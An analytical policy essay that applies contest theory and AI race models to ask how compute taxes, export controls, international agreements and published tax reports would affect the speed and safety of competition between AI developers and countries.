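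Contest theory gives a reason to doubt that the tax would slow everybody down, which is the benefit that might persuade a government to accept a narrower lead. In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Che and Gale study two lobbyists who compete for a political prize. The one that spends more wins, and neither gets its money back. Che and Gale note that the results also apply to research, where a limit on each firm's spending could raise total spending and bring the innovation sooner.

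Suppose winning is worth 10 to the leader and 6 to the laggard. Each side randomises its spending, because the other could narrowly outbid any amount it knew in advance. The laggard spends nothing 40 per cent of the time, since the leader can always outspend it. This lets the leader spend less too. On average the leader spends 3 and the laggard 1.8.

If nobody may spend more than 2.9, the leader can no longer outspend the laggard. If both spend the full 2.9, each wins half the time. The laggard then expects to win 3, slightly more than it spends, so competing is just worthwhile, and total spending rises from 4.8 to 5.8. A much tighter limit does reduce the total, because the total is lower even if both sides spend as much as they are allowed.

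A limit that nobody can exceed is an extreme kind of threshold. In a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Kaplan and Wettstein look at limits that contestants can exceed at a higher cost, like the luxury tax that some American sports leagues charge on large payrolls. When both sides face the same schedule, the limit doesn't change their chances of winning or the total they pay, including the tax. But part of that total goes to the tax, so they buy less of whatever wins the prize. This is the closest result to a progressive compute tax, and it is encouraging because the tax slows both developers without helping the laggard catch up.

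Che and Gale's reply, *Caps on Political Lobbying* (2006), shows that the paradox returns when a measure raises the stronger side's costs by more than the weaker side's. The competition becomes more even, and the two sides' total costs go up. The table applies the three papers' equations to the example. Its figures are averages, and "research" means spending after tax.

| Policy | Leader's research | Laggard's research | Total | Leader's chance of winning |
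|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 70% |
| Limit of 2.9 each | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Limit of 2 each | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 50% tax on both | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 70% |
| 100% tax on any research above 2, for both | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 70% |
| 50% tax on the leader alone | 3.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 55% |
| 200% tax on the leader alone | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 28% |

The 50 per cent tax on the leader alone doesn't reduce the leader's research. If the leader did less, the laggard could win with little research and would try to, so the leader keeps up its research and pays the tax. The laggard sees that the leader now has less to gain from winning, and does 50 per cent more research. Only a tax above about 94 per cent brings total research below its original level, and at that rate the laggard is more likely to win than the leader.

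A tax could also slow some developers more than others without naming any of them. Che and Gale's reply includes a case in which contestants can use effort as well as money, and a limit on money holds back the better fund-raiser more. In AI, a limit on compute would hold back a developer that relies mainly on compute more than one that relies on clever methods.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, find that a politician who wants as much money as possible may do best to exclude the lobbyists who value the prize most. The same can happen in the example if there is a third developer who values the prize at 5.5. As long as the leader takes part, the third developer stays out and the other two spend a total of 4.8. If a tax drives the leader out, the remaining two value the prize almost equally, and together they spend about 5.3.

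Che and Gale (2003) conclude in *Optimal Design of Research Contests* that when contestants are unequal, a buyer of research should handicap the most efficient one. A government trying to slow the race has the opposite goal, so it should be wary of taxing the leader harder, since a buyer would choose that kind of handicap to speed research up.

The result depends on the highest spender always winning. In the Tullock contest that Jensen and colleagues use, spending more improves the odds but never guarantees a win. If the prizes are worth 10 to the leader and 6 to the laggard, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total research, the leader spends 2.3 on research and the laggard 1.4. A 50 per cent tax on the leader alone lowers its research to 1.7 and raises the laggard's to only 1.5, so the total falls from 3.75 to 3.2. Any tax on the leader lowers the total in this contest.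 Fu and Wu, who study how to design Tullock contests, also find that the conventional wisdom of levelling the playing field doesn't generally hold.

Two further results limit the paradox. Pastine and Pastine, in *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that if the politician already prefers one side, tightening a binding spending limit always reduces total spending. Customers who are loyal to one AI developer might have a similar effect. Kirkegaard (2008), in *Favoritism in Contests*, shows that a percentage handicap doesn't cancel a fixed head start. A compute tax works like a percentage handicap, while a leader's existing models are more like a head start, so a government couldn't simply cancel the lead with a tax.

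The AI race probably falls between the two kinds of contest, since a developer with twice the compute doesn't always win but luck doesn't decide everything. A moderate surcharge on the leader alone might slightly slow the race or slightly speed it up, while a uniform tax slows it in both kinds of contest.

### Unequal prices and safety

Unlike these contests, the model by Jensen and colleagues includes safety. It lets a government charge each developer its own price for compute. The paper discusses subsidies, but a tax on one developer also changes who has the cheaper compute.

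Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Once compute is cheap enough for that developer, its rivals practically can't compete, and it can turn its attention to safety. A smaller subsidy can do harm because, unless the safety penalty θ is low, safety gets worse before it improves as the developer's price falls. They warn against judging moderate policies by what happens in extreme cases.

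The result holds only if developers lose something in a disaster (d above 0). With d = 0, θ = 1 and the numbers from the earlier examples, the chance of safety is 64 per cent for two equal developers and rises to a limit of about 74 per cent as the favoured developer's compute gets cheaper. It goes no higher because the rival has almost no chance at the prize and nothing to fear from a disaster, so it stays careless.

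When one developer is better at turning compute into capability, whom to help depends on θ and on who can cause a disaster. If either developer can cause one, Jensen and colleagues find it safer to subsidise the weaker developer when θ is low, because both are willing to invest in safety and helping the leader would push the weaker one to cut corners. When θ is high, helping the leader is better because it relieves the pressure on the more dangerous system. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better whenever θ is above −1, which covers every case where safety reduces performance.

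The next table shows the matching taxes, calculated from their equations. The leader gets twice as much capability as the laggard from the same compute, and d is 0. If both developers were like the laggard, each would have 4-to-1 odds of not causing a disaster. Each tax is 100 per cent, and the developers choose again once it applies.

| Chance that neither developer causes a disaster | θ = 2 | θ = 1 | θ = 0 |
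|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 61.6% | 59.4% | 63.2% |
| Tax on both | 63.2% | 59.4% | 55.0% |
| Tax on the leader alone | 61.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Tax on the laggard alone | 63.3% | 60.3% | 57.3% |

Taxing the leader alone is never the best choice in the table. When θ is 1 or 2, taxing the laggard is safer. When θ is 0, taxing the leader does less damage than taxing the laggard or both, but taxing neither is better. The differences are small for such a large tax, except in the last column, where safety does not reduce performance and any tax mainly reduces how much safety research developers can afford.

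Taxing the less careful developer, whoever is ahead, can also increase the risk of disaster. Jensen and colleagues first treat a developer as careful if it believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers' beliefs are far enough apart, subsidising the careful developer is safer than subsidising its rival. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidising the careful developer can make the race more dangerous.

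The analysis also covers a developer that is careful because it has more to lose in a disaster. In many cases, it is then safer to help the less careful developer. With a comfortable lead, the reckless developer has less need to race, and the careful one won't give up as much safety to catch up. If the careful developer gets the help instead, the reckless one falls behind and sacrifices safety to stay competitive.

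### What does a leader do with a wide lead?

In the 1980s, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied patent races with several steps, in which one firm can get ahead of another. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap closes. A follower that is far behind becomes discouraged, which lets the leader relax.

The running patent-race example shows how strong this can be. When two firms each need one more discovery, each spends 0.53 a year, and the first one finishes after 3.4 years on average. If one firm instead needs two discoveries, it spends only about 0.06 a year and the leader spends 0.31, not much above the 0.25 it would spend with no rival. The first finish then takes 7.4 years on average. (This is a calculation with Lee and Wilde's payoffs, not an example from Harris and Vickers.) A tax would therefore slow both firms if it set the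 laggard back, but speed both up if it let the laggard draw level.

A slower leader isn't necessarily more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its whole lead to improve safety because it gets the same reward whether it wins narrowly or by a long way. A real developer might prefer to use its lead to build a stronger product or finish earlier.

Suppose that a successful team's payoff of 1 rises by 2 for every unit of its score. A leader with a capability of 0.8 then gets s(1 + 2(0.8 − s)) from a safety level of s. This is highest at s = 0.65, so the leader accepts a 35 per cent chance of disaster even with no rival, and widening its margin can't make it safer. Jensen and colleagues similarly warn, about their own result on large subsidies, that even an enormous advantage may not bring the risk close to zero if developers value capability for its own sake, for example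 because they want advanced AI sooner.

The danger to the leader itself may still make it careful. But D/e is only an upper limit, and a government that wants the leader to reach that limit would need another tool, such as an audit or a charge for unsafe conduct.

### Does the laggard give up or gamble?

The discouraged firm in a patent race can only spend more or less. An AI developer that falls behind can also take a shortcut that might put it back in front or cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include this option, because in it only the winner builds its AI and everybody knows who will win.

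Return to the case where the tax widened the leader's margin and raised its safety to 0.6. The second team expects 0.3 from accepting defeat. Suppose it finds a shortcut with a 10 per cent chance of winning safely and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster before anybody wins. The shortcut is worth 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.31, so the team takes it. The overall chance of disaster rises from 40 to 48 per cent, which cancels two fifths of the improvement that the wider margin brought. If the team hated losing as much as a disaster (e = 1), it would accept any risk for the slightest chance of winning. (The shortcut is an addition to the model.)

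In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in this position. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other. In every round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it.

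Unsafe choices raised a player's chance of a setback, and winning or tied players who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a player who was unsafe in every round, and half that for a player who was unsafe half the time. Players could see both sides' previous choices, earnings, risk and progress.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. They were more often unsafe in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later. (One figure caption gives that difference the wrong way round, but the regressions agree with the main text.)

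The findings about falling behind come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. For a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe development, that would raise the chance to about 57 per cent. The rival's last move mattered more, with the odds of an unsafe choice about 80 per cent higher if the rival had just made one.

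The title is stronger than this evidence supports. The effect of position is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the regression leaves out each player's first choice. The effect also depends on the player's own last move. Among players who had just been unsafe, those in front were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers say their results show associations, not causes.

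The paper also cites earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win. But all of this evidence concerns private risk, where a player who gambled and lost didn't hurt the rival or the public, and nobody paid a tax. The experiment is a reason to worry about pushing a laggard further back, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a company.

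Since developers respond strongly to a rival's last move, special treatment of the leaders could aim to make them safer instead of slower. In the unevenly connected races that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulate, forcing the best-connected developers to always be safe makes many others safe too. In long races, one such developer out of a thousand is usually enough. Paying a smaller number of safe developers more, or speeding them up, doesn't have the same effect.

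Like a charge on unsafe conduct, this can suppress risks worth taking in a long race. The simulations have hundreds of developers or more, while the frontier has only a handful, and a real leader that slowed down to be careful might lose its place. Still, using a threshold to decide who must pass a safety audit avoids the main problem with using one to decide who pays more for compute. If the laggard also had to pass a time-consuming audit before it could overtake, the leader could be careful without giving up its lead.

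## What happens when only one country taxes?

A government can tax only the developers within its reach. If the leading developer is American and the second is Chinese, an American tax slows only the leading developer, and the Chinese government can respond with a tax or a subsidy of its own.

### One developer in each country

Suppose each country has one developer. As in the earlier example, the leading country's developer has a capability of 0.8 and the trailing country's has 0.6. Rivalry e is 0.5, each developer has a fixed budget, and capability is proportional to compute. The table applies the D/e formula of Armstrong and colleagues, whose model doesn't include countries or taxes.

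| Tax | Leading country's developer | Trailing country's developer | Margin D | Highest safety D/e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 20% in the leading country | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 87% |
| 20% in the trailing country | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 20% in both | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 67% |

A tax in the leading country makes the race more dangerous because it removes the lead that let that country's developer be careful. At a rate of 33 per cent, the two developers are level and neither takes any precautions. At 100 per cent, the leading country's developer falls to 0.4 and the other leads by 0.2. The chance of disaster is then back at 60 per cent, so the country has given up its lead without making the race safer.

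The trailing country gains by taxing its own developer. The developer would lose the race anyway, and a 20 per cent tax makes the winner safer, which raises the trailing country's payoff from 0.2 to 0.3. A 100 per cent tax would let the leader choose total safety and raise that payoff to 0.5. To get more than 0.5 by winning, the trailing country would have to subsidise its developer enough to increase its compute by over 75 per cent, and the leading country would have to not respond.

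The result depends on e. If e is 1, the trailing country gets nothing from a rival's safe success, so it gains nothing by taxing itself, and any chance of overtaking is worth taking. Rivalry between governments may be closer to this than rivalry between companies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that may use a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. When the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up with the leader, but highly adversarial states can't count on that restraint.

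### Why would each government set the rate too low?

The patent-race example shows how much national and joint interests can differ. Suppose each country has one firm, and each government sets a tax or subsidy on research before the firms choose their spending. Each government counts its own firm's profit plus its own tax revenue. The rates below are calculations from the published payoffs.

| | Best rate for the two countries together | Rate each government chooses alone | Average time to finish, together and alone |
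|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Wilde's race | 96% tax | 8% tax | 6.4 and 3.7 years |
| Loury's race | 239% tax | 3% subsidy | 4.2 and 2.2 years |

A government acting alone sets a low tax rate because a higher one would mostly make the other country more likely to win. In Lee and Wilde's model, it sets a tax at all only because a firm slows down when its rival does. In Loury's model, a firm spends slightly more when its rival spends less, so each government prefers a small subsidy.

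The gap remains when the race also endangers the public. Suppose whoever finishes first in Lee and Wilde's race imposes an expected loss of 5, split evenly between the two countries. The best joint tax rises to 220 per cent, but each government acting alone chooses only about 18 per cent, because it counts only its own country's half of the harm and can't stop the other country's firm from finishing.

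James Brander and Barbara Spencer explained the case for subsidies in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983). In their model, two firms from different countries do research to lower their costs and then compete for sales in a third country. A subsidy commits the home firm to more research, and the foreign firm cuts its own because it expects to sell less. Each government therefore subsidises, although both countries would be better off if neither did.

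Scott Barrett applied similar reasoning to pollution in *Strategic environmental policy and international trade* (1994). A government may let its exporters pollute more than its own citizens would want, because lax rules help them take sales from foreign firms. If the firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the result reverses, because strict rules raise the home firm's price, the foreign firm raises its own, and both earn more. Jensen and colleagues also warn that countries may regulate AI too little in order to outcompete their rivals, though their model does not include international competition.

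### Does the rival slow down too?

All these results depend on how the rival responds. Gan works this out for labs, in the model with a prize and a shared hazard. When one lab holds back, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize, which changes what it gains from speed in two ways. A head start improves a lab's chances most when those chances are near 50 per cent, so a rival whose chances rise from a third towards a half has more reason to hurry. But a rival that is more likely to win already has more at stake, so a further improvement in its odds adds proportionally less.

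Write Π for the prize and B for what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If N labs are nearly level, the rivals slow down when

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up when the prize is smaller than that. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the value Gan assumes, so his labs don't react to a slight restraint by one of them. With two the threshold is zero. Two level countries would therefore always slow down together, at least a little.

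When the countries aren't level, Gan's derivation implies that a rival with a chance p of winning slows down if Π/B is above (1 − 2p)/p². The threshold is 1.25 for a rival with a 40 per cent chance and 4.4 for one with a 30 per cent chance. A rival with more than a 50 per cent chance always slows down. A tax in the leading country is therefore more likely to make its rival speed up than a tax in the trailing country is.

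Even when rivals slow down, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three labs. Gan starts from a race in which each lab puts half its compute into capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability | Probability if all three are restrained | Share of the common rule's reduction |
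|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Countries, like labs, share the danger and compete for a prize, but the percentages for labs don't carry over to countries. A national tax slows every developer in the country, so a country with two of the three leading labs would achieve more than a single lab can. A government may also consider its public's losses, which the labs in Gan's model ignore. But it may value control over AI far more than a company values market share. Gan's labs also start even and learn nothing from each other, whereas a trailing country can copy the leader.

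### How far can a leading country slow down?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower that copies the leader as well as doing its own research. Its research advances it at a speed a, and copying closes a share δ of the capability gap each month. In the paper's calibration, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from copying. If the leader stops, there is less to copy as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

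Because the follower copies the leader, a tax on the leader also eventually slows the follower. Suppose the leader moves at a speed of 1 and the follower keeps pace, with 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. A tax then cuts the leader's speed to 0.8. The gap narrows until copying supplies only 0.6, and the follower then moves at 0.8 too. The lead falls from 6 months to 5.6, and the time the leader could pause without being overtaken falls from 12.1 months to 10.4. (These figures are calculated from Gan's formulas for constant speeds.) But the capability gap shrinks by a quarter, which would mean a quarter less safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

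In Gan's full calibration, a leader stays ahead as long as it puts about 0.86 per cent of its compute into capability research. A 100 per cent compute tax would leave it with as much research compute as a 25 per cent share gives without the tax. If the lab kept the same shares, only a tax of about 5,700 per cent would bring it down to the threshold. That is reassuring for a government considering an ordinary tax, but the follower in this calibration is weak. Its own research matches what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce, and a follower that relied less on copying would catch up sooner.

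A leading country can also raise the danger without losing its lead. The next table gives Gan's results for policies that only the leader adopts while the follower races at full speed. The middle column assumes the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, and the last column assumes the follower goes on to finish too.

| Leader's policy | Global catastrophe probability if the first finish ends the danger | If both countries finish |
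|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute in research and 25% in safety | 41% | 86% |
| 2.5% in research and 5% in safety | 57% | 83% |
| Research that uses older models | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 97% | 99% |

The hazard ceiling does badly because it slows the leader late, when systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. A constant compute tax should avoid this problem because it causes most of its delay early. A capability tax that rises steeply near the end would delay the leader at about the same point as the ceiling does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a capability tax worked because it rose steeply, but there was no foreign rival.

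### What can chip export controls teach?

The closest real example of compute becoming more expensive for one side is the US restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022. In the D/e model, such controls have the same effect as a tax in the trailing country, except that the leading country imposes them.

In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. He estimates that this kind of policy could add 1.5 months by cutting the follower's own research speed by 25 per cent, or 2.9 months by halving its copying rate. Research speed grows with the square root of compute in the model, so the 25 per cent cut in research speed would take a 44 per cent cut in compute, equivalent to a tax of about 78 per cent. These estimates don't show which policy is stronger, because the two cuts differ in size. In Gan's simpler formula with constant speeds,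 a 10 per cent cut in either the follower's research speed or its copying rate adds about 0.6 months.

Chinese developers did not fall steadily further behind after the controls began. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* compares models' scores on a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model scored 9.3 per cent higher than the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent higher in February 2025.

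Efficiency made up for some of the missing chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, in late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, worth roughly $5.6 million. The run used H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the American rules. A 20 per cent tax on that run would have cost about $1.1 million. But the $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and experiments, which are often the larger expense.

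This evidence has serious limits as a guide to the effects of a tax. The controls restrict quantities, so a developer willing to pay more still has no legal way to buy the best chips. Stockpiles, smuggling and computing rented abroad weaken the controls. Unlike a tax, they also raise no money for the country whose developers they slow. Nobody knows how far ahead the American models would be without the controls, and user votes may miss differences on hard tasks. In these figures, progress from copying would also look much like progress from greater efficiency.

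In December 2025, President Trump announced a measure closer to a tax. He said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. The effect of such a charge also depends on the Chinese government, which had urged Chinese companies earlier that year to avoid a weaker Nvidia chip.

Slowing a rival down could also make it more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* proposes testing ways to reduce lagging competitors' temptation to catch up through risky development, though the players in its experiment were individuals, not governments.

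### Matched taxes and charges at the border

If both countries tax compute at 20 per cent in the D/e example, the leader's safety falls only from 0.40 to 0.33, compared with 0.13 when the leading country taxes alone. To keep the margin at 0.20, the trailing country would have to charge 29 per cent, and it might well refuse to set a higher rate than the leading country. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount to capability, equal rates are enough to preserve the margin.

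Faivre and Cen warn that AI firms may move activities to another jurisdiction, especially when a tax depends on where data centres are. A government could reduce this by taxing its own developers on the compute they use anywhere, including cloud services they rent abroad. It could also charge foreign developers for the compute used for the models they sell in its market, much as the European Union charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods.

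Such a border charge applies to only part of a foreign developer's business. Suppose a Chinese developer makes 30 per cent of its sales in the United States and the American tax is 20 per cent. If the charge covers 30 per cent of the developer's training compute, the average price of all its training compute rises by only 6 per cent. A developer with no American customers pays nothing, and neither does a military project. The charge would protect American developers' sales at home, but they would still pay the full tax on what they sell elsewhere. Refunding the tax on exports would help them compete abroad but would undo much of the slowdown the tax causes.

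Governments would also have to agree to any of this, and the United States and China are still far from agreeing on a common tax rate. Axios reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced an AI-incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

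The leading country could also offer the other one technology in return for stopping. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too narrow nor too wide. A tax in the leading country could therefore help or hinder such a deal, depending on the size of its lead.

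### How long would an agreement last?

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines when two countries would keep a promise to pause capability research. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time, and the country that waited gets 0.6. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its research and the cheater gets 1.

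A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent, because its expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from keeping the agreement. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring each country needs to reach that chance, and neither will accept a monitoring cost above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, the agreement works only if countries have at least 6.9 months to respond.

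That time shrinks during the pause. Compute keeps growing, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster, in 12 months at the start but only 5.7 after two years. The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Several changes would move that date:

- Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.
- Requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends it to month 25.5.
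- Compute that doubles every three months instead of six brings it forward to month 10.9.

A tax that kept slowing the growth of compute in both countries would therefore make a pause last longer. A constant tax, which lowers compute only once, would help less. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and didn't depend on copying, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement couldn't begin unless monitoring became cheaper.

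The dates depend heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When he uses the risks from his own takeoff scenario, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody. The agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, countries have less to gain from pausing, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

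A pact to match taxes would be less ambitious than a pause. A country that secretly refunded a 20 per cent tax would gain about one to two months, so it would have less reason to cheat than under a pause. But both countries would also gain less from keeping the pact, and they would still need a way to detect secret refunds, perhaps through tax records.

### Is a tax by one country futile?

The argument against taxing alone is that it is futile, because other countries will build whatever the taxing country doesn't. Gan's figures support this argument if the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes. In that case, even a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 per cent. The same pause lowers it from 80 to 29 per cent if the danger ends when the leader finishes, for instance because the leader can then defend everybody against the follower's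 systems. So the disagreement is largely about what the first country to finish could do next.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing isn't in a country's own interest. They trace the case for racing to four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- A country that controls it while its competitors don't could dominate the world.
- A country's security depends on who gets that power.
- Somebody else is racing, or soon will be.

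They doubt that the winner could dominate completely and that rivals are bound to race. They also argue that, even if all four assumptions are true, supporters of racing underestimate its dangers. Misaligned AI might take over, a rival might start a war to stop the leader, or rapid change might break down one social system after another. The winner would face these dangers too, and because they have different causes, doubting one gives little reason to doubt the rest.

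Their payoffs are 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. If a catastrophe is worth 0, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint once it carries more than a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. A country would then hold back if it expected its rival to do the same. Racing is still better against a rival that races, since holding back is then worth 0.

To change that, losing has to be less terrible than the supporters of racing think. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent when both race and 20 per cent when one does. Racing against a racer is then worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and holding back is better if losing safely is worth more than 1.5. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put little weight on the exact payoffs, and these probabilities are illustrative.)

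A country gives up much less by adopting a modest tax than by quitting the race. A leader six months ahead would still be ahead after losing a month or two. But in the D/e model, the tax makes the leader less safe, because the leader cuts precautions to protect its smaller lead. This loss of safety would be smaller if today's leaders aren't using their lead for safety anyway.

The answer also depends on what China is doing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They recommend that the United States work on safety alone and with others, and warn that trying to reach superintelligence first could provoke the race that supporters of this strategy take for granted.

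## What would tax reports tell rivals about each other?

To collect a compute tax, a government needs each developer to report how much compute it used. If rivals see these reports, they learn something about their positions in the race, which could make them more or less careful, apart from any effect the tax has on their budgets.

Rivals might see each other's tax reports if the government publishes them or somebody leaks them. They might also work out each other's spending from revenue totals. Suppose two developers pay a 20 per cent tax on compute spending and the government announces it raised $4 billion. A developer that paid $1.8 billion knows its rival paid $2.2 billion and so spent $11 billion on compute. With three taxpayers, each would learn only what the other two spent together.

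### Knowing nothing, knowing yourself, knowing everyone

Armstrong and colleagues solve their race model for three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. If tax returns measured capability perfectly, publishing them would move a race from the second case to the third.

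Suppose two teams have the highest level of rivalry (e = 1) and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2 (µ = 2). A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. If it starts from total safety and gives up 0.1 of safety, its chance of winning rises by about 0.05. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it faces an extra 10 per cent chance of disaster, so it loses 0.05 on average. Cutting safety therefore gains nothing, and both teams choose total safety.

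A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. When both capabilities are public, the D/e rule applies. The next table applies these rules to two pairs of teams and to the average pair.

| Capabilities (e = 1, µ = 2) | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know both |
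|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

Publication makes the close race far more dangerous and the lopsided one completely safe. Rivalry and the importance of skill determine which effect is larger on average. These percentages come from the published formulas for two teams.

| | No capabilities known | Only one's own | Everyone's |
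|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but they note that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when µ and rivalry are both low, as in the first two rows. By their formulas, publication is riskier when e = 0.5 and µ exceeds about 1.67, and it never makes the race safer when e = 1.

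The value of µ matters so much because private knowledge leads to disaster mainly when every team is weak, whereas public knowledge does so when the top two teams are close in capability. With two teams and a large µ, doubling µ cuts the risk under private knowledge to a quarter, but the risk under public knowledge only to about half. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when µ and rivalry are low and to keep it secret otherwise, though they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

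### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Their competitors are states, and a state whose score is k₁ beats one whose score is k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

(The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not rivalry.) The number m measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead determines the outcome. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning when m = 6 and a 98 per cent chance when m = 40.

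Luck makes it less dangerous for rivals to discover that they are equally capable. If two states know that their capabilities are equal, their payoffs imply a safety level of 2/(m × rivalry), up to a maximum of 1. (This is a calculation from the model, not a formula in the paper.) At a rivalry of 0.9, they choose total safety when m = 2, a safety level of 0.37 when m = 6 and only 0.06 when m = 40. Publication still lets states that are far apart relax, so it does more good than harm when m is low.

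Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. In the case they plot, public knowledge becomes riskier when m rises above 6. As m grows without limit, their results converge on those of Armstrong and colleagues, so the two papers disagree about what kind of race to expect, not about how rivals reason. Both groups find that a race is never more dangerous when nobody knows anyone's capability than when each competitor knows only its own.

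Gan's calibration is closer to the kind of race that depends more on luck, because a month's lead changes a lab's odds only slightly. But he didn't estimate it from real races.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own quickly. By 1961, when Washington learned of its mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Accurate public figures might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik instead intensified competition, because it showed Washington that it was narrowly behind and led Eisenhower to give the American satellite programme priority again. Both effects are plausible, but these cases can't show which is more common, since the researchers picked them as illustrations.

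### How quickly must a rival see that you have stopped?

A tax return might also help developers hold back together by showing each that the other has stopped. In the main version of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh then add a random delay. In their example, the hazard is twice the proportional gain from scaling, and each firm knows that the other is rational. Both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium if the average delay is shorter than 15 periods, but if it is longer, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes.

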